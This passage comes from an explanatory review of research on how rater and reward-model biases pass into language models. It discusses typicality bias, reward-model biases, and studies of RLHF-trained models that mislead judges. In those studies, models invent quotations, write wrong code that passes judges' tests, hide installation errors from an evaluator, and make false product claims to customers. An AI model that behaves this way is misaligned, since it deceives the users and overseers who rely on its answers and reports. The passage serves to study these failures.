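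A second check covered four preference datasets and five base models. The base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one in 52–62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for quality, and because models made some or all of the judgements in two of the datasets.

### Why a taste for the typical narrows the output

The effect on the trained model follows from the solution for the ideal policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose for simplicity that training starts from the base model, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_{\text{base}}$. The typicality term contributes a factor $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Combining the two powers of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

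$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the second factor is constant, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If one answer was originally $k$ times as likely as another, it becomes $k^\gamma$ times as likely. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which widens every such gap.

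Suppose a base model chooses among three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, so $\gamma = 3$. The cubes of the probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives the trained model's probabilities, about 78%, 17% and 5%. If $\alpha$ were 0, the probabilities would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, so in this idealised setting a reward for quality alone would not reduce variety among equally good answers.

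The weights from HelpSteer cannot be used directly in this formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.03 on the total. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is then 1.29, which changes 50, 30 and 20% to 55, 28 and 17%. An exponent of 3 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.014. The weight on the total is even smaller for longer answers, although their total log-probabilities also differ by more. The regression is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

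The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so typicality bias multiplies that model's probabilities by $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. This still favours conventional text, but fine-tuning may already have narrowed the distribution.

### Asking for a distribution

If preference training mainly changes which answer a model gives first, the tuned model may still be able to produce the others. Zhang and colleagues try to recover them with a prompting method they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of a single joke.

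Suppose a model is so collapsed that it gives only one response to any prompt. If asked for a joke, it always returns the most typical one. A request for five jokes with probabilities still produces only one response, but that response describes a distribution, and a program can draw a joke from it. In principle, this could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly, if the tuned model states the probabilities accurately.

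Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of that condition by asking models to name a US state and comparing the results with a large collection of web text. The probabilities GPT-4.1 stated were much closer to the web frequencies (a KL divergence of 0.14) than its answers when it named one state at a time (0.54). A plain list of states, each counted equally, had a divergence of 0.44.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one piece at a time. The automatic scores below, averaged over several models, measure how much the pieces differ in meaning, from 0 to 100. For the human ratings, people scored pairs of pieces from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

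| | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic scores, between 59% and 89% of the improvement came from asking for several pieces at once. By the human ratings, asking for probabilities accounted for a larger share of the improvement in poems and stories, but not in jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possibilities, and 87% when the prompt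 also asked for probabilities. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of Tülu 3 70B's answers at different stages of training. The base model scored 22.5. After direct preference optimisation, the model scored 5.3 with single requests and about 15, or 66.8% of the base model's score, with verbalized sampling. The tuned model could therefore still produce much of the variety missing from its ordinary answers.

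The method uses more tokens, and it lowered writing quality for some smaller models. The Tülu experiment also doesn't show how much of the original loss came from typicality bias. Measuring this would require removing the bias from the preference data and retraining the model, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

### Where the variety is lost

Models' answers can lose much of their variety before preference training starts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

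In the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and direct preference optimisation removed another 4 percentage points. In the Instruct version, which answers directly, fine-tuning removed 38% and preference optimisation another 23 points. Both versions finished with slightly more than a third of the base model's diversity. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

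Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes from the training examples. The Think version learned from the outputs of just two other models, while the Instruct version learned from a broader mixture. Human raters are unlikely to explain all of the Instruct version's 23-point loss, because a GPT model judged some of its preference pairs.

Some loss of variety is desirable, since a model that stops making mistakes also stops giving many different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among only the correct answers and found that 38% of the original loss remained on a set of short programming tasks and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. This remaining loss matters most in tasks such as fiction, where users may want several good options, but it also reduces the benefit of attempting a hard problem many times.

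Suppressing the Think version's written reasoning did not restore the variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone cannot undo the loss. Their experiment supports this for suppressing written reasoning, but they did not try verbalized sampling, which recovered variety in Tülu.

Fine-tuning can also increase variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people on three large opinion surveys. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio above 1 means the model varies less than people do. They tested four models already tuned to follow instructions, and three started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 real survey responses, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey.

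On programming problems, two of the models started with more variety than human programmers and two with less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. Small amounts of data sometimes made results worse at first. One model's ratio on a US survey rose to 2.2 before it recovered.

These results concern supervised fine-tuning, which reproduces the variety of its examples if there are enough of them. But in preference training, if the reward favours typical text, collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not restore the variety.

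If raters pass on a taste for typical text, the tuned model might also show it when judging writing by people or other models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version of each model wrote short stories and judged stories by the other family. As measured by an outside base model, the tuned models' stories were less surprising per token than the base versions' stories, by 7–9% for OLMo-2 and 24–25% for Zephyr. Nearly all of this change had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

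Their judgements barely changed in the same direction. When the models were asked which of two stories was better, no tuned model's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts and models with 7 billion parameters, so it can't exclude a rise of about 5 points on the pairs with the largest differences. It also didn't test reward models, which learn directly from raters' choices. The result is evidence against a general shift in these models' preferences, but a reward model could still have made their writing more typical.

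Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to build pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability. They could not do it reliably, because raising the randomness of the writing made stories less predictable but also introduced contradictions, such as a river that both appears on a map and is missing from it. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a preference for typical text is hard to interpret, since some of it may be a reasonable preference for text that makes sense.

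### Length, format and jargon

Researchers had documented a preference for long answers well before the work on typicality. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer answers, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the apparent improvement. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that people perceived fewer factual errors in assertively worded answers.

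Length, tone and quality often vary together, so a correlation in ordinary data cannot show which of them a rater or reward model is responding to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, flattery or vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites, rather than the first rewrite and the original, so that both versions had been through the rewriting process.

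For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs and asked three people to judge each one. They also scored the pairs with four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset, Skywork. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only about 13% for structure, because people and reward models chose lists about equally often. Conflict was also substantial for flattery, although the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did overall.

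The conflict rate probably overstates how much reward models and people disagree. A majority of three people is a noisy measure of what people want. Participants could also call a pair a tie, which the study counts as not favouring the version with the added feature. A reward model that scored that version even slightly higher would then count as conflicting with people who had no preference.

Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices. People on balance mildly disliked the features that raised an answer's score.

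### Biases that the raters may not share

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18.

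A reward model can turn even the smaller gap into a consistent preference. Raters who choose jargon 54.4% of the time still reject it nearly half the time. But a reward model that fits their average preference perfectly will score the version with jargon 0.18 higher every time, if nothing else differs. Best-of-$N$ would therefore select jargon consistently, and reinforcement learning at $\beta = 0.1$ would turn an even split into about 85 to 15 in favor of jargon.

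This explains how a slight preference among raters could become a strong one in the model, but it does not explain the models' preference for vague answers. The training labels correlated with vagueness about as strongly as the judgements of the people in the experiment did, yet the reward models chose vague answers far more often than people did, possibly because features occur together in real answers. For example, if vague answers mention more aspects of a question, a reward model may learn to reward vagueness along with breadth.

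A reward model can thus have a bias that is weak or absent in people. Such a bias is not inherited, because it fails the first test, that the raters have it too. Hiring different raters might not remove it. The developer would then have to change which answers the raters compare, or how the reward model learns from their choices.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that these reward models differ from people in general than that they differ from the particular people whose choices trained them. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited new participants, who may have had different tastes from those who labelled the training data. Zhang and colleagues also describe the Skywork labels as a hybrid rather than purely human.

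To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that had lost a comparison, rewrote each one to contain one of the five features, and labelled the new version as still worse than the winner. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1 points). Conflict rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for structure, where the reward models had not favoured the feature more than people did. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

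Changing the labels therefore changed the reward model's preferences, which is part of the fourth test of inheritance. But the new labels came from a rule rather than from raters, and the experiment didn't test how a chat model trained on the corrected rewards would behave.

### What remains after correction

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now select their training data to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such efforts had worked in five reward models, one older and four recent ones near the top of a public ranking.

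The test for length bias used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, one of about 170 words and another of about 480. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. The older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, apparently because attempts to remove the preference for length had gone too far. They sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

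All five reward models penalised expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. The reward models scored wrong answers higher without this phrase, although a wrong answer does less harm if it expresses doubt. When only the correct answer had the phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Optimising a chat model for these scores would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

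Fein and colleagues corrected some of these biases without retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, before it calculates the score. The researchers averaged these lists for answers with a feature, such as hedging, and for otherwise similar answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents the feature. They then removed the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along this direction:

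$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

This reduced the biases for length, against uncertainty, and for answers in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the same test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and did not change after the uncertainty correction. The method also worked on new prompts. When reward models chose the best of 64 answers, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

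The method did not work well on two other biases. Removing the direction for agreement with the user also reduced agreement with users who were right. The reward models also scored text higher or lower when it resembled the output of particular language models. The correlations between resemblance and score averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A reward model could acquire such a preference without raters, from the language model it was built on or from the synthetic answers in its training data.

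Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every token it wrote. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause.

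One plausible explanation is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, so a length penalty rewards the model for dropping them. A reward model that already gives lower scores to expressions of doubt won't counteract this. The penalty may also have been stronger than necessary, because the reward model in this experiment was one of the newer ones that had already given long answers lower scores in the mathematics test.

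Standard evaluations can miss this kind of shift because they score a fixed set of answers. That set may include few answers that are both short and overconfident, while optimisation can make such answers common. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score based only on the fixed set can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to tell the two apart. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different starting models, then checking the resulting answers for length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

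## Errors that raters fail to notice

Raters' blind spots let errors survive training, and they may also lead a model to make its errors harder to spot, because a model rewarded for approval can earn more reward that way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether this happens when no one intends it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry" (U for "unintended") to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers build a deceptive model on purpose.

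Their paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and became a standard reference. As recently as November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* called it "the closest prior result" to its own subject. But a re-examination has found serious problems in how the models were trained.

### Training for approval

The experiment used two tasks with checkable answers. The first came from QuALITY, a reading test. The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The correct answer was the one that several readers without a time limit had settled on. The second task came from APPS, a programming benchmark. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests (34 on average) for that problem.

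Wen and colleagues started from models with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on examples, and applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards.

- Reading, task-specific reward: a reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study.
- Reading, general reward: a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one.
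- Programming: there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, judges had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for that problem.

The programming reward imitated human judges fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between people's verdicts and actual correctness.

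New judges then assessed output from the models before and after this training, without knowing which version had written what. On the reading questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
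|---|---|---|---|
| Change in judges' approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On questions that both versions of the model got wrong (last row), the trained model's errors were more convincing. The increase was 24.1 points for reading with the task-specific reward and 18.3 points for programming. When the model had been trained on the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

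Wen and colleagues found that correctness hardly changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward. Combined with the figures in the table, this implies that wrong answers the judges accepted grew by about 9 points as a share of all answers, while right answers they rejected shrank by about 2 points. So in that condition, the judges' extra errors came from accepting wrong answers, not from general confusion.

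The judges spent at least as much time on the trained model's output as on the initial model's. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Even so, between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, causes models to give misleading answers.

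### What the convincing errors looked like

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but what the initial model made up was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model invented quotations with precise figures for the economic benefits to Britain and Australia, and the judge cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also defended one answer consistently, whereas the initial model sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other. The trained model's faulty reasoning about cause and effect was also harder to spot.

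When judges checked programs with three to five tests they had written, the trained model's wrong programs could pass them all, while the initial model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the initial model's passed 58.3%, yet the judge recognized only the initial model's program as wrong. The trained model's code also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Judges who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests instead, which the programs tended to pass.

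### The story that the reward model never saw

To extend this work, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the reading experiment with the general reward in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track). Reward again rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But they also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

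The published code suggested why, since it cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was necessary, but the limit in the code was less than an eighth of that. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories and found that, for 86–88% of questions, the shortened version did not contain enough information to settle the answer. Without that information, a policy can do little better than guess and then write a persuasive argument for its guess.

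The reward model had even less information, because it saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. It could not check the argument against the story, so it could reward little except how convincing the argument sounded. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it, so a reader could easily have missed the difference.

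The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense code, which could instead explain the tangled programs. Still, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

They then repaired the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, and replaced Llama 2 7B, whose context window was too short, with Llama 3.1 8B. They also made the policy reason before choosing an answer. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking, which they define as the training reward rising while true accuracy falls, disappeared.

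### How much the repair explains

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full stories, but the reward hacking was still absent.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but in the ablation the information was missing and the hacking didn't return. The new model or the new prompts must have helped prevent it. The new prompts included a check that marked whether each quotation matched the story word for word, and the reward model was instructed to distrust any that didn't. Invented quotations were among the original model's most effective tricks, so this check may have removed much of the benefit of bluffing. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the researchers didn't have the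 resources to test the changes separately.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow. In the original human study, accuracy under the general reward fell by only 1.8 points on 250 questions, a difference that could easily be noise. More importantly, approval rose without a gain in accuracy. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises may still have learned mainly to persuade.

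The re-examination also included no human judges, so it shows that a properly informed model can learn to be right more often, but not whether its remaining errors become more convincing. Both can happen together. Suppose judges accept 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rises from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that judges accept would then fall from 24% to 20% of all answers, even though each remaining error would be more likely to fool them.

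Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments. The experiment with the task-specific reward model was also missing the story, so its result is just as doubtful. The programming result is more reliable.

### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues first posted their findings in December 2025, with a reply from the original researchers. The researchers say they left out the story deliberately to simulate realistic supervision, since people with little time cannot check every answer against a long source. Earlier experiments on AI debate had also withheld the passage from judges. The researchers still regard the result as unintended because they had not prompted the model to deceive, fine-tuned it on deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power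 to avoid it.

The point about hurried judges has some force, because a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed and the judges in the human study had three. But even a hurried judge can search the text for a quotation. Before the reinforcement learning, the human judges were right on 57–59% of reading questions, which suggests that the passage helped them at least a little. A reward model without the passage is an extreme version of a hurried judge. As Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the earlier debate experiments had other help, such as opposing arguments and verified quotations.

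The comparison with hurried judges also does not explain why the policy should see only a fragment of the story. That limit comes from the training software, not from any weakness in the raters. The reply describes the work as a "model organism", a model that researchers build to exhibit a problem so that they can study it. But the paper presented the training as a standard pipeline, a claim that is hard to defend for the reading task.

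### Did the model inherit anything from raters?

The programming experiment is the better evidence under the four tests of inheritance. People did have the weakness, because they checked programs with a few simple tests and accepted about 30% of the initial model's wrong ones. The reward had the same weakness, but only because the researchers built it that way. No reward model learned it from human comparisons, so the experiment doesn't test whether a real rater's blind spot would pass into the scores.

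In the reading experiments, the reward model was not given the story, which is a simpler explanation for its failure to recognise errors than its raters' mistakes. It would have struggled even if every human verdict in its training data had been correct. The general reward model was trained on verdicts from Chatbot Arena users, who had never judged these passages.

The evidence on optimisation pressure comes mainly from comparing models before and after training. In all three experiments, human judges approved wrong answers more often after training, but they did not assess intermediate stages or different strengths of the penalty $\beta$. The models trained on true correctness come closest to the fourth test, in which the judgements are changed and the training is run again. Their reward came from an answer key instead of an imitation of human judgement. The comparison shows that the reward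 matters, but not what would happen with more careful raters.

### Missing information and blind spots

A judge who doesn't have the story and a judge who reads it but overlooks a false claim can both approve the same wrong answer. The first judge needs the story, while the second needs more time or training, or a tool that points to the error.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the first case mathematically. Their judge is fairly sensible, but sees only part of what happened and has to form a belief about the rest. In simplified notation, training then rewards

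$$r_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[r(s')\big]$$

Here $s$ is what happened, $o(s)$ is the part the judge sees, and $B$ is the judge's belief about what could have produced $o(s)$. The policy's reward depends on how good its work looks given $o(s)$, rather than on the work's real value $r(s)$.

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and the judge believes that 90% of logs without errors come from successful installations. The judge then values a failure with a hidden error at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and a failure with a visible error at −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with this gap of 1.8, the judge prefers the hidden failure 86% of the time. The judge reasons correctly from the visible log, but would choose differently after seeing the full one.

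Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such judgements leads to a policy worse than the best one available, that policy makes its results look better than they are more often than the best policy would, gives up real value to make a good impression, or does both. Developers who know what the judge could not see and what the judge believed about it can sometimes work out the true reward. In other cases, several different rewards would produce identical judgements, so collecting more comparisons cannot distinguish between them.

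The reading experiment mostly shows this kind of failure. Its correct answers came from people who read without a time limit, so people can usually find the errors if they have enough time. The programming judges had the complete program and could run any test they liked, but they rarely tried large or complicated inputs. This is closer to a real blind spot, although a longer time limit might have reduced it.

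Missing information can do similar damage when the judge is a language model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only what model judges saw on seven benchmarks. What the judges saw mattered more than which of three judges was used, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On question answering and instruction following, when a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the relevant material, the answers ended up worse than the originals. Showing the judge about a tenth of the source material provided almost all of the benefit. If people are similar, a hurried rater might need to read only a few relevant paragraphs.

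### Later evidence from human judges

No one appears to have published a repeat of the original human study with the training faults fixed. The closest later experiment involving people is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see a table of each product's features, so the customer had to ask about them. This avoids one of the problems in the reading experiment, because the assistant had the information it needed to answer honestly.

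Liang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants, one on feedback given right after the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome, such as the customer finding out whether the television had the required resolution. In both cases a larger language model played the customer and gave the feedback. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the two assistants in ten scenarios.

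| | Feedback right after the conversation | Feedback after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the more honest assistant about the same as the other one. Changing what the simulated customer knew and retraining produced a much more useful assistant. This is the kind of intervention the fourth test requires, although a model, not human raters, made the judgements.

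The human study compared two trained assistants, so it does not show how either had changed from the original model. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured that change in the version trained on immediate feedback, using a language model to classify the assistant's claims. When the product table did not say whether an item had the feature a customer wanted, the assistant claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the item lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The assistant's own estimates, measured separately with multiple-choice questions, did not deteriorate in the same way, so the training seems to have changed what it told customers more than what it took to be true.

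Together these results are good evidence that training on the approval of poorly informed judges can produce false claims, even when the model has the facts. They are weaker evidence that models inherit raters' blind spots, because the simulated customer could not have known that the claims were false, and people lowered their ratings once they learned the outcome.

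## Biases that come from the pretraining text

A model can share its raters' biases without having learned them from the raters. The people who wrote its pretraining text had many of the same biases, so the model may have picked them up before anyone rated its answers. When developers train the same base model on different preference data, a bias should persist if it comes mainly from pretraining and change if it comes mainly from the raters.

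### Three human biases in tuned models

An early study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), seemed to be evidence against pretraining as the source of models' biases. It gave language models versions of the questions psychologists had used to demonstrate three biases in people.

- Decoy effect: an option looks better next to a clearly worse version of it. Someone choosing between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60 may pick the cheaper one. If the shop adds a $400 phone rated 50, more people pick the $350 phone, although nobody wants the new one.
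- Certainty effect: people give extra weight to guaranteed outcomes. They tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second pair is just the first with every chance multiplied by four, so even a dislike of risk does not justify the switch.
- Belief bias: people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. People accept it more readily than the same argument about invented things.

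The bias score is the share of cases in which the model picks the target option when the trigger is present, minus the share when the trigger is absent. For belief bias, the target is the correct verdict, and the trigger is a conclusion whose believability favours that verdict. A score of 0 means no bias, and a positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as humans.

| | Decoy favouring the dearer option | Decoy favouring the cheaper option | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
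|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, with RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, base | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

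The certainty and belief scores rose in every model family. The decoy results were less consistent, partly because the tuned T5 nearly always chose the more expensive option even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make that choice more frequent.

Most of these comparisons concern instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. Only the last GPT-3 model was also trained with RLHF. Its certainty score was much higher than the instruction-tuned version's, but OpenAI has not published exactly how the two differ.

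A score near zero also doesn't prove that a base model is free of the bias. The base GPT-3 chose the last option in almost every decoy question, whatever that option was. A model that can't tell valid arguments from invalid ones is unlikely to show belief bias, and in the GPT-3 family bias rose with accuracy. When Itzhak and colleagues started the prompt with a few unrelated choices to show the format, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the base Mistral's certainty score jumped from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. In that case tuning may have exposed a bias that was already there. The other base models' scores stayed low, and the study left the origin of the biases open.

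### Swapping the tuning data

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the origin with a method they call cross-tuning.

1. They chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose tuned versions had different biases. On valid arguments, for example, the tuned OLMo had a belief bias of −0.32 and the tuned T5 one of 0.50.
2. They tuned each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language-processing tasks.
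3. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly added weights. This made 12 models.
4. They measured 32 biases in each model and treated the scores as a list of 32 numbers.
5. They checked whether the lists were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same instruction data.

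The choice of seed had some effect on bias scores, which varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. Averaged over three seeds, the retrained models' bias scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original tuned models, so retraining reproduced the original biases only roughly.

Even so, the bias patterns followed the base model more than the instruction data. On average, the patterns of two models with different bases were 12% further apart than those of two models with the same base. For instruction data, the difference was 4%. A clustering algorithm given no information about the models' training sorted them into two groups, which matched the base models with two exceptions.

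The groups still overlapped heavily. On a standard measure of separation with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. In an analysis with a separate score for each test scenario, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect, about half as strong as the base model's.

To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues had used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and might leave more of the base model intact than full training would. They therefore repeated the analysis on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on one of two datasets. The biases again followed the base model.

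OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment shows the influence of the whole pretrained model rather than of its text alone. It is also only indirect evidence about preference training, because neither instruction dataset contained comparisons between answers and no reward was involved. Cross-tuning shows that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the solution for $\pi^*$ keeps much of the base model's pattern of biases after fine-tuning. Training with a reward could still strengthen or weaken a bias that survives a change of instruction data.

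### What reward models keep from their base models

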